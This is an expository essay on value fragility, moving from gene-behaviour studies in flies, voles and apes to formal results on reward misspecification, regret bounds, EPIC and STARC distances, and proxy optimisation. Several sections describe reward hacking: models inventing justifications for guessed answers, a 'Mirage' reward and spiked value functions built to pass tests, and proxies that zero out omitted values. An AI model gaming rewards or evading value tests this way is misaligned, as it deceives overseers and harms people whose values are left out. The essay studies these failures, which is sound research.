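In 2005 Ebru Demir and Barry Dickson altered the gene so that some females spliced it in the male way and some males in the female way. Khamsi (2005) reported in *Fruitflies tap in to their gay side* that the flies swapped courtship roles. Females with the male form courted other females, and males with the female form lost most of their normal courtship. The press release, which the same evolution blog reposted as *fornicating female fruitless flies* (2005), claimed that "a single gene is all that is needed"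 for the behaviour.

That exaggerates the gene's role, because its protein would do nothing without the rest of the fly's nervous system. The gene works more like the bit in a satellite navigation system that chooses between two routes stored elsewhere. Even in ordinary flies, comparing the gene letter by letter is misleading. A brother and sister can have identical copies of fruitless, yet only the brother courts females, because their cells process the same sequence differently.

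Researchers have also changed the social behaviour of a mammal through one gene. Prairie voles, which are small rodents, form lasting pairs, while the closely related meadow voles live alone and mate with several partners. Male prairie voles have more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral forebrain, a region involved in reward. Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, used a virus to carry the gene for this receptor into the same region in male meadow voles. When given a choice between their partner and an unfamiliar female, the treated males preferred their partner much more strongly than untreated males did.

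This experiment raised the amount of one protein in one part of an adult brain but did not edit the DNA that a vole inherits, so it can't show how many bases separate a faithful vole from a promiscuous one. It also depended on circuits that meadow voles already had. Lim and colleagues noted that the receptors for dopamine, which pair-bonding also requires, have a similar distribution in both kinds of vole.

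Removing a gene can also have much less effect than expected. Oxytocin, another hormone, seemed essential for bonding in prairie voles. In experiments reviewed in *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, oxytocin infused into a female's brain made her prefer a partner over a stranger, and a drug that blocks its receptor prevented the preference. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to breed three lines of voles without a working copy of the receptor's gene. Males and females from these lines still preferred their partners to strangers in more than one kind of test, and the mothers gave birth to viable pups.

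The group called this result surprising in a later review, *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*. One possible explanation is that a brain that grows up without the receptor learns to rely on other signals, whereas a drug suddenly disrupts a brain that has always used it. The drugs may also have affected more than the oxytocin receptor. The voles had lived with their partners for a week before the test, so it could have missed a delay in bonding.

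Changing the gene *fruitless* reversed an animal's courtship, while deleting the oxytocin receptor left pair-bonding in place, so knowing that two animals differ in one gene doesn't help much in predicting how differently they will act. These experiments can't show how often a random change has a large effect, because the researchers chose genes they already suspected were important.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

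Bonobos are the closest living relatives of chimpanzees. On average the two species differ at 0.421 per cent of the bases outside the sex chromosomes, according to *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution*. This is about a third of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Popular accounts nevertheless describe chimpanzees as warlike and bonobos as peaceful.

Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, checked this in the field. Observers followed one adult male at a time and recorded every aggressive act he committed or suffered, from charges and chases to physical attacks. They watched 12 bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 2,047 hours and 14 chimpanzees in Tanzania for 7,309 hours. Dividing the number of acts by the hours of observation gives these rates:

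| Acts per 100 hours | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| The male attacks another male | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Another male attacks him | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| The male attacks a female | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| A female attacks him | 4.0 | 0.2 |

The median male bonobo was involved in 2.8 times as many aggressive acts per hour as the median male chimpanzee, and 3.0 times as many acts involving physical contact. But male chimpanzees attacked females more often, and they joined forces in 13.2 per cent of their attacks, compared with 1.0 per cent for bonobos. Male chimpanzees sometimes kill other chimpanzees, while nobody has confirmed a killing by bonobos. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may fight less often because their fights are more dangerous, since an opponent can call on allies.

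Other comparisons give different results for total aggression. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) cites a field comparison with the opposite result, in which 10 male chimpanzees in Uganda showed more contact aggression than 11 male bonobos. Its own data, 3,243 aggressive acts among 189 apes in 22 zoo groups, showed no overall difference between the species. As in the wild, though, female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did. Aggression also varied a great deal between groups of the same species.

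The popular contrast therefore holds for killing and for relations between the sexes, but not for how often males fight. No one could have predicted any of this from the 0.421 per cent difference between the genomes alone. The wild groups live in different habitats, and bonobos don't compete with gorillas for food, so the genomes may not account for all of the difference in behaviour. Zoos remove much of the difference in habitat, so the pattern of attacks between the sexes is the better candidate for a genetic explanation.

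### What heritability measures

People differ from one another at about 0.1 per cent of their bases, and they also differ in what they care about. To find out how far these differences are connected, researchers estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for:

h² = Var(G) / Var(P)

Var(P), the variance of the trait, measures how much people differ in it, and Var(G) is the part of that variance due to genes. Researchers often estimate heritability, Var(G)/Var(P), by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If generosity scores correlate at 0.50 between identical twins and at 0.30 between fraternal twins, heritability is roughly twice the difference, or 0.40. The method assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in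 equally similar surroundings.

A 2015 review of 2,748 publications, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. A separate review of 134 studies estimated the heritability of personality traits at about 0.40. Political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable too. In 2005, John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found that genes had an important influence on American twins' political attitudes but a smaller influence on which party they identified with.

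Psychopathic traits, such as a lack of guilt and of concern for other people, are also heritable. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues analysed teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Britain. They estimated that genes accounted for 67 per cent of the difference between children with extremely callous and unemotional traits and the rest. But no single gene appears to produce these traits, and behavioural traits usually depend on a great many variants, each with a tiny effect. In 2022 Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues searched the DNA of 85,359 people for variants linked to antisocial behaviour in general, and found significant ones in just one gene, FOXP2.

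A heritability of 0.67 means that genetic differences account for 67% of the variation in a trait within a population. It doesn't measure the distance between two genomes or two sets of values, and it doesn't show how many bases are involved or how much people differ. If everybody in a village rated honesty between 8.9 and 9.1 out of 10, the heritability of those ratings could still be very high. Heritability also doesn't show how far genes are responsible for a trait. Nearly everyone has two legs because of human genes, yet the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, since most people with fewer lost one through accident or disease. If all parents loved their children equally, the heritability of parental love would be undefined because there would be no variation to divide up, even if genes were entirely responsible for the love.

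We also can't tell whether two people behave alike by counting the bases that differ between their genomes. Any two strangers' genomes differ by about 0.1 per cent, whether or not either person is callous. A callous man is much closer in DNA to his kind brother than to a callous stranger, though he may behave more like the stranger.

### Can genes specify a value directly?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the genome can't directly specify values about things people have to learn about. Genes can connect a sugar detector to a feeling of reward, because taste cells develop in predictable places. But a child forms the concept of death from experience, and the neurons that come to represent it probably won't be in the same place in every brain. Turner inferred that no gene can wire those neurons to fear. According to shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope,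 genes supply crude reward circuits and human values grow out of them through learning.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that this makes the mind too much of a blank slate. If genes supplied only a few crude rewards that everybody shares, he would not expect abstract moral and political values to be heritable. He would also expect genetic influence to fade with experience, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Shard theory assumes that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random, but Miller cited brain scans in which the wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is also heritable. He also thought Turner's argument proved too much, because genes can build a spine without having to locate a finished one, and he saw no reason why they should have to locate a finished concept.

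The comparison with the spine leaves out part of Turner's point. Genes can act on the spine because it develops in the same place in every embryo, but the place where a brain stores a learned concept may vary from person to person.

Heritability includes every route from genes to a trait, however indirect, so the heritability figures don't settle the matter. Enthusiasm for basketball could be heritable just because height is heritable and tall children get more praise when they play. Similarly, genes that make some people more easily frightened or more sensitive to approval could make political views heritable without any gene specifying a political concept. The rise in heritability with age also fits this account, since adults can choose friends and work that suit their inclinations, and these choices then strengthen those inclinations. In the cortex, genes could affect how many connections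 grow and how quickly they change, but leave the particular connections to chance and learning.

Miller's evidence is strong against the view that genes only give everybody the same few rewards. But it doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim that genes can't point directly at a learned concept. That claim doesn't imply that learned values can turn out in any way at all. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother, though a gosling that hatches in front of a person follows the person. No gene contains a description of the mother, but a crude rule and ordinary surroundings reliably produce attachment to her.

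If many human values develop like the gosling's attachment, two people with almost the same genome could come to value quite different things in unusual surroundings. Values that genes specify in more detail, as they specify a fly's courtship, would be affected less by surroundings and more by changes in those genes.

### Does the size of the genome limit the complexity of values?

Yudkowsky's older essays trace human values to our evolved genes. Some of his readers conclude that the values can't be more complex than the genome. The genome has 3 billion bases at two bits each, which comes to 750 megabytes. The part that affects values must be much smaller, since a lot of human DNA has no known function and much of the rest builds livers and bones.

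The argument is sound for whatever comes from the genome alone. But the genotype-phenotype map has two inputs, and the surroundings can add information. If v stands for a person's values and K for the length of the shortest description, as before, then apart from a small correction

K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e) + K(F)

K(g) is at most 750 megabytes, but a lifetime's experience could contain far more. For example, a monk may care about the exact wording of a prayer that isn't in his DNA.

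Defenders of the argument might say that they mean only the values that all humans share. This excludes prayers and national anthems and makes the cap more plausible. The cap is still not strict, because people everywhere also share surroundings that affect their values, such as adults who feed and talk to them.

A large language model takes up far more memory than the genome, and some people also use the cap to explain why such a model can describe human values well. The difference in size shows only that the model has room for those values, not that it contains them.

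Limiting the length of a specification also does not limit how much harm a small change can do. The cattle virus that Sanjuán and his colleagues altered has a genome of about 11,000 bases, roughly 270,000 times shorter than the human one, yet a random change to a single base is far more likely to kill the virus than a similar change is to kill a human.

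## When two close value functions recommend similar outcomes

We can put a limit on how much harm a small difference can do if we compare the finished value functions instead of the texts or genomes behind them. Let f again be the original value function and g the altered one, both scoring every state from 0 to 1. If every score in g is close to the corresponding score in f, the best available state according to g will score almost as high under f as the best available state according to f.

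### Close in every state

A couple ask a friend to choose a flat for them. Her score for every flat is within 0.05 of theirs. Their favourite has a garden, and they score it at 0.80, so she scores it at 0.75 or more. She picks a different flat, so she must score that one at least as highly, which means the couple score it at 0.70 or more. By the couple's scores, her choice is at most 0.10 worse than their favourite, which is twice the largest possible difference between their score and hers for any flat.

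In general, suppose that f and g differ by at most e in every state. As before, x_f is the best available state by f, and x_g is the best by g. Then

f(x_g) ≥ g(x_g) − e ≥ g(x_f) − e ≥ f(x_f) − 2e

so the regret, f(x_f) − f(x_g), is at most 2e. (We can replace g(x_g) with g(x_f) because no available state scores higher than x_g by g.) The regret reaches 2e only if g underrates the best state by e and overrates the chosen state by e.

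The bound is the same whether the friend chooses from ten flats or ten billion, and it doesn't weaken if the friend searches harder. Two value functions this close are therefore not fragile, however powerful the agent. If the agent settles for a state within d of its best, the bound rises only to 2e + d. The bound also covers gambles, because if two people's scores for every outcome are within e of each other, so are their average scores for any gamble.

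The proof uses the errors at only two states, the best one and the chosen one. The friend could be badly wrong about a damp basement that neither she nor the couple would ever choose, and the outcome would be the same. But the two states depend on what is on the market, so a guarantee for every possible market requires accurate scores everywhere.

### Repeated decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. A reward function gives the agent a number at each step, and the agent looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each state) with the highest total. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

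Suppose two reward functions differ by at most e at every step. For any policy, the two totals then differ by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

The argument about the flats applies to these totals too, so the best policy for one reward function falls short of the best possible total under the other by at most 2e/(1 − γ). If e is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 2 rather than 0.02, but with rewards between 0 and 1 the largest possible total is 100, so the loss is still at most 2 per cent of the scale.

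### Why the choice can still jump

A small loss doesn't imply similar behaviour. Anna and Ben never chose the same Sunday trip, although their scores differed by only 0.01. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies when a slight change in reward changes an agent's best policy.

If one action is clearly best in every state, a small enough change in the agent's values does not alter its choices. In a single choice, an option that beats all others by more than 2e according to f is also the best according to g. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change can switch the agent from one to the other. Xu proves this by raising the long-run value of one tied action by a tiny amount and working backwards to a reward function that would produce the new value. This function differs from the original by at most 1 + γ times that amount, but an agent that had chosen at random among ten tied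 actions would go from taking the one Xu raised 10 per cent of the time to always taking it.

Xu uses the result to explain some failures of language models. If training rewards only the correct final answer, a model earns as much by guessing the answer and inventing a justification as by reasoning soundly. A slight change in the reward could tip it from one to the other. The switch loses almost no reward, as the 2e bound requires. A reader who wanted sound reasoning may lose a great deal, but that reader's values were never close to the reward, which scored the two answers the same. Xu notes that designers can also make use of ties, since a small penalty for wordiness or a small bonus for the right format can steer a model towards better behaviour.

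These jumps occur in perfectly optimal policies, which real training may not reach. Xu also proves that the jumps don't occur under entropy regularisation, a common method that rewards an agent for keeping its choices somewhat random. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose a trip with a probability proportional to exp(score/0.1). Anna then goes to the sea 52.5 per cent of the time and Ben 47.5 per cent, so their behaviour is nearly the same. However, the randomness also leads to an occasional bad choice. If they could also spend Sunday in a car park, which Anna scores at 0.30, she would do so about once in 280 trips.

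### One peak or two

Some choices vary continuously, such as how long to brew a pot of tea. Suppose that t minutes of brewing are worth

f(t) = 1 − 0.04(t − 4)²

so that four minutes is ideal. Somebody who brews it for half a minute too long loses 0.01, and somebody who brews it for a whole minute too long loses 0.04. Doubling the mistake makes the loss four times as large. Any smooth function with a single rounded peak behaves like this near the top, where its slope is zero. If c measures how sharply the peak curves, moving a small distance d away from it costs about ½cd².

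The loss can therefore be much smaller than 2e. If g equals f plus a small, smooth error with slope s at the peak, the best choice moves by about s/c, and the loss is about s²/(2c). Halving the error everywhere divides the loss by four.

According to *Formalizing the fragility of values*, similar values recommend similar outcomes when they resemble a convex loss function, a bowl-shaped measure of how bad each outcome is. A small change to the bowl moves its lowest point, the best outcome, only slightly, provided the bottom is rounded. If the bottom is flat, a small change can move the lowest point from one side to the other, although the outcomes on both sides are almost equally good.

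When a value function has two peaks of nearly equal height, a small change in the scores can move the best choice a long way. Suppose a family planning a garden party scores mid-June at 0.80, mid-September at 0.79 and the hot weeks between them at 0.30. If the person sending the invitations scores mid-September at 0.81 and everything else as the family does, the party moves by three months, but the family loses only 0.01. A date halfway between the two would be much worse for both, because it would fall in the hot weeks.

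The jump loses the family little value because they like September almost as much as June. If storms made September worth 0.10 to the family and the organiser still scored it at 0.81, the same jump would lose them 0.70. A second peak in g is therefore dangerous when f has no matching peak, which can't happen if the two functions are close in every state.

### Close on average

Closeness on average gives no such protection. Suppose f assigns a million options values spread evenly from 0 to 0.999999, and g equals f except that it scores the worst option 1 instead of 0. The average difference between f and g is one millionth, and their correlation is about 0.999994. But an agent that chooses the option with the highest value under g picks the worst option under f.

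Averages are misleading here because the agent picks the option with the highest score, which is the mistaken one. But a tester who draws options at random will almost always draw one that f and g agree about.

An average error can still guarantee a limit on regret if the test covers every option well enough. If every option makes up at least a share p of the test data, and the average error is a, no single error can exceed a/p, so the regret is at most 2a/p. With a million equally common options and an average error of one millionth, this bound is 2, which is more than the whole scale. Guaranteeing regret of at most 0.02 would require an average error a hundred times smaller.

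In 2024 Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that when a reward function is learned from a suitable fixed data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But they also proved that for any fixed average error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. They found similar problems when training also penalises the agent for straying from its earlier behaviour, as training on human feedback often does.

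### What stronger optimisation does

Cross and colleagues, who gave the example of the railway agent that prefers a crash, also model how an agent's power affects the outcome. They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a value function g, which scores each state, along with a starting probability for each state and a power k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the average score never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores arbitrarily close to the top.

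For instance, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the starting probability of each state by exp(k·g(x)) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all four settings of the railway switches start out equally likely, it gives these results:

| Power k | Probability of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
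| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

An agent with exactly human values would reach an average of 0.87 at k = 10.

In a larger world, weak optimisation for the wrong values can help before stronger optimisation does harm. Suppose there are a million states. Half are worth 0.9 to people and nearly all the rest are worth 0.1, and the agent values these states as people do. The one remaining state is worth 0 to people and 1 to the agent. If every state starts out equally likely, the average value to people rises steadily from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.90 at k = 50, because the agent is mostly moving from poor states to good ones. Someone who watched only this range would see no sign of the harm at k = 200, where the average is below 0.001.

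### How strict a test must be

Cross and colleagues use the term proxy condition for whatever similarity to human values the training process guarantees. In the finite model described earlier, g may differ from f in at most a fraction β of the N states.

If people regard no state as perfect, a single tolerated error lets a catastrophic g through, meaning one that leads to the worst outcome under every optimiser. The threshold is therefore

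β ≥ 1/N

Any smaller β would force g to equal f everywhere. For the four railway states, a tolerance of 25 per cent is too large. A junction with 30 switches has 2³⁰ settings, more than a billion, so the tolerance would have to be below one in a billion.

If people score M states at 1 and use at least three different scores overall, the threshold rises to

β ≥ (M + 1)/N

A catastrophic g must be wrong about all M perfect states, because if it gave any of them a score of 1, some optimiser could settle there. If people use more than two scores, g must also be wrong about at least one imperfect state. The states that g scores highest must be among the worst by f. If g were right about every imperfect state, these worst states could have the top score only if all imperfect states were equally bad.

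This threshold understates the risk, because it counts a value function as catastrophic only if it leads to disaster under every optimiser. Suppose 9 out of 100 states are perfect, and g's only mistake is to score the worst state at 1. Ten states then tie for the top score. This g is not catastrophic, since an agent could settle on a perfect state, but a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities ends up in the worst state one time in ten.

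Counting exact disagreements can also make harmless values look bad. If g is f multiplied by 0.99, g differs from f in the value it gives every state that isn't worth 0, but an agent that acts on g always chooses as people would.

### A thin spike

A test might instead allow small differences in score. In their continuous model, Cross and colleagues describe a state by n numbers between 0 and 1, and require value functions to be continuous and to reach both 0 and 1. The function g passes if the probability that it differs from f by more than α on a randomly sampled state is below β. They prove that for every f and all positive α and β, however small, a catastrophic g can pass.

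Their proof hides a narrow spike in the value function. Take a world with a single dial, and suppose that people value a setting x at exactly x, so they want the dial at 1. The test samples settings evenly and allows differences of more than 0.02 for less than 0.1 per cent of them. We can build a catastrophic g that passes in three steps:

- Raise all values below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower all values above 0.99 to 0.99. No value changes by more than 0.01.
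- At x = 0, the setting people like least, add a spike that reaches 1 and is only 0.0003 wide.
- Around x = 0.5, add a dip that reaches 0 and is 0.0006 wide, because g must reach 0 somewhere.

Large differences occur only inside the spike and the dip, which together cover at most 0.09 per cent of the dial, so g passes the test. Since g reaches a score of 1 only at x = 0, a sufficiently powerful agent turns the dial almost all the way to the setting people like least. With a thinner spike, g could pass a stricter test too.

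The theorem holds for any sampling method that spreads probability smoothly over the states. A tester who happened to check the exact worst state could rule out an agent that heads for that state, but not one that heads for a state almost as bad.

The spike in this example is extremely steep. If the error in g can't change faster than some rate L as the dial turns, a tall spike has to be wide, so a small average error limits the largest error. With one dial and an average error of a, the largest error is at most about √(2aL). For example, an average error of 0.0001 and a rate of 2 give a largest error of at most about 0.02, so the regret is at most about 0.04.

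This protection weakens rapidly as the number of dials grows. With ten dials and the same rate of 2, an error of 0.2 fits inside a ball of radius 0.1. That ball fills only about one part in four billion of the space, so an error there would barely raise the average error.

Like the finite results, this theorem does not show how common catastrophic value functions are. Cross and colleagues themselves call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strong test, the most natural value functions will mostly serve people well. (A further theorem of theirs concerns agents that value all the right things but in the wrong proportions.)

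### Looking for a rare error

The 2e bound would rule out these spikes, but it is hard to verify that two functions are close everywhere. Suppose that f and g disagree about a share q of all states, and a tester checks n states at random. The chance of missing every disagreement is (1 − q)^n. To reduce this chance to 5 per cent, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

samples. If the functions disagree about one state in a million, that is about three million samples. At one per second, the test takes five weeks. If only one of the 2³⁰ settings of the 30-switch junction ends in a crash, the tester needs about 3.2 billion samples, or 102 years.

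Random sampling also covers only the kinds of state that the tester draws. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a good result on test data is weak evidence of how a reward function will perform once an agent optimises it, because the agent then moves to different states. A tester could instead train an agent on g and see what it does, since the agent will go to the spike. But this takes a lot of computation, and a poor result could come from a bad reward function or from training that failed to optimise a good one.

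A good outcome can also hide a difference in values. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A as long as it is available. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's last choice.

### Comparing reward functions with EPIC

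Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare reward functions without training an agent. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't work, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by 10 or adding 3 to every reward changes no choices in an endless series of decisions.

Potential shaping doesn't change the best policies either. In the children's game of "warmer, colder", a parent might give a point for every step towards a hidden present and take one away for every step back. Walking in circles earns nothing, so the hints help the child find the present without giving them a reason to do anything else. In general, potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long series of steps, these additions cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting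 state.

The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, called EPIC, is designed to be unaffected by all of these changes. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. EPIC first converts R to a standard form without shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are random states and actions. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the standard forms of two reward functions over a chosen sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none and 1 for perfectly opposite rewards. It is called a pseudometric because two different functions can have a distance of 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes it suitable for identifying reward functions with different numbers but the same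 best policies.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the best policy for the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards, and K measures how well the sample covers the steps that the best policies would take. If the agents often take steps that are rare in the sample, K is large. Even a uniform sample guarantees only that K is no more than the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 100 states and 4 actions, that could be 40,000. If γ is 0.99, ‖R‖ is 1 and no reward exceeds 1, the bound then tells us nothing unless D is below about 0.0000016. The true regret may be far lower.

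Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward function, Mirage, to defeat such measures. In their simulated maze, an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. They measured Mirage's distance from the true reward using steps taken by a randomly moving agent, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They did the same for a reward function that a program had learned from examples with known rewards. They then trained agents on each reward function and scored them by the true reward, where higher numbers are better.

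| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 |
| Learned from examples | 0.0358 | 0.0337 | 0.0261 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 0.0170 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Measured on random steps, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the learned reward does, and on expert steps it looks identical to the true reward. Yet it produces a far worse agent. Only the mixture reveals the problem, because it includes steps that get around the wall and then stray from the route to the goal. This supports Gleave and colleagues' advice to sample a wide range of plausible steps, but the mixture could also miss a thinner spike.

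EPIC has another weakness with rewards learned from data. Its standard form uses rewards for moves between random pairs of states, including some that never occurred in the training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the learned rewards for such moves can be inaccurate.

A large EPIC distance between two reward functions doesn't prove that regret will be high. In a world that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same, so even opposite rewards cause no regret. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment.

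### STARC and what its guarantee leaves open

Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance in a particular environment. Their STARC distances remove shaping and scale, as EPIC does, and also ignore changes that leave the average reward for each action in each state the same. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, a reward of 1 for reaching either state is equivalent to a reward of 2 for reaching one and 0 for reaching the other.

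For any STARC distance d, there are positive constants L and U for which

L·d ≤ worst regret ≤ U·d

where regret is a share of the difference between the best and worst possible totals. "Worst regret" here covers any move from one policy to another that the wrong reward rates at least as highly, not just a move to its best policy. The distance is 0 exactly when both rewards put all policies in the same order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to read one version of the scale: values near 1 mean nearly opposite orders, and almost all reward functions fall near the middle.

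EPIC has no guarantee of this form. Its bound on regret is relative to the size of the rewards, which may be large even when the agent has little to gain. An agent might therefore lose nearly everything it could have gained while the loss is small relative to the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies the same way in every environment.

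Skalse and colleagues tested the measures in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, calculating regret for 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that combined differences in the same way. Another STARC distance reached 0.873.

A small distance between two value functions means little until we know U, because L and U depend on the environment and the version of the distance. In the earlier example, g misjudges only the worst of a million options. One STARC distance, which averages the squares of the differences, puts f and g about 0.0017 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Another, which uses the largest difference, puts them 1 apart. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are equivalent up to constant factors, but here the factor is almost 600, and it grows with the number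 of options.

In large environments, the distance also has to be estimated from samples, which can be inaccurate. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was 0. Their estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.26 for a reward with an extra target and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The three estimates were in the right order, which is enough to rank learned rewards, but an estimate this far off can't support a guarantee of low regret.

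### Rewards that never conflict

Under a stricter standard, no change of policy would raise the total reward measured by f while lowering the total measured by g, or the reverse. In 2022 Joar Skalse, Niki Howe and colleagues called pairs of reward functions that meet this standard unhackable. According to *STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies in the same order or at least one gives every policy the same value.

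An example with three prizes shows why the standard is so hard to meet. Suppose f scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, while g scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. Both functions rank the prizes in the same order, so agents with f and g make the same choice between any two prizes. But suppose the choice is between the middle prize for certain and a gamble with a 55 per cent chance of the best prize and a 45 per cent chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 0.55 under both functions, so an agent with f takes the gamble and an agent with g takes the middle prize. If agents can choose at random between actions, as policies in this theory can, almost any difference in the spacing of the scores produces such a conflict.

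The theorem is about whether a conflict exists, not how large the resulting loss is. In this example, the two functions differ by at most 0.1, so the regret can't exceed 0.2, and the agent that turns down the gamble loses only 0.05 as measured by f.

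## Leaving a value out compared with weighting it wrongly

An agent may care about everything people care about but in slightly wrong proportions, or it may not care about one of those things at all. Both errors can be equally small when measured as a distance between value functions. Their consequences can still be very different, because an agent with limited resources takes resources away from whatever it doesn't value.

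### What happens to a value the agent ignores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, features that people want more of. In one example, a website chooses which posts to show. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. A feed gets a score for each of these, and its true value is the sum of the four scores. Attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The best feed scores 5 on all four, for a total of 20.

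Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designer gives the system a proxy (a value function used in place of the true one) that counts only revenue and engagement quality. If no score can fall below zero, the system ends up with 7.07 on each of these and zero on the other two attributes, a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the true value rose at first, then levelled off and fell quickly, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

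To see why, suppose the system has found the highest-scoring feed and community well-being is still above its minimum. The system could then lower well-being slightly, use the freed attention to raise revenue, and get a better score, so this can't have been the highest-scoring feed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the world settles into the state that such a proxy ranks highest, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level.

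How bad that is depends on how low the attribute can go. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of true value, however low, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough up or down makes the state either infeasible or worse than that level. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the agent eventually drives true value below any given level. The theorem applies to any optimisation method that brings the proxy to its maximum.

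Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, the agent keeps giving up more of something scarce for less and less benefit from something plentiful. (Their proof also assumes that values and costs are sums over the attributes and that costs don't flatten out.)

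### Three goods and a fixed budget

A family has £100 to spend on food, heating and medicine, and an agent does the shopping. If the amounts are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the worth of a budget to the family is

0.5 ln x₁ + 0.3 ln x₂ + 0.2 ln x₃

Because of the logarithms, each extra pound spent on a good adds less worth than the one before. One more pound adds about 0.5/x₁ if spent on food, 0.3/x₂ on heating and 0.2/x₃ on medicine. If these amounts were unequal, moving some money from the good with the lowest to the good with the highest would increase the total worth. They are therefore equal in the best budget, which makes spending proportional to the weights, with £50 for food, £30 for heating and £20 for medicine.

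An agent with different weights divides the money according to its own. If the family's weights are w and the agent's are v, and both add up to 1, the loss is

D = w₁ ln(w₁/v₁) + w₂ ln(w₂/v₂) + w₃ ln(w₃/v₃)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the KL penalty in OpenAI's training run is named after it. Multiplying all three amounts by c adds ln c to the worth, so a loss of D is as bad as losing a share 1 − e^(−D) of the budget and spending the rest perfectly.

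| Agent's weights for food, heating and medicine | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.6% |
| One third each | 6.7% |
| 0.301, 0.499, 0.2 | 9.6% |
| 0.5625, 0.3375, 0.1 | 4.3% |
| 0.6125, 0.3675, 0.02 | 26% |
| 0.624, 0.375, 0.001 | 59% |
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 | everything |

If an agent knows only which three goods the family values and weights them equally, it wastes less than 7 per cent of the money. Leaving out medicine does unlimited damage, even if the agent has the right ratio of food to heating, because it then spends nothing on medicine and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

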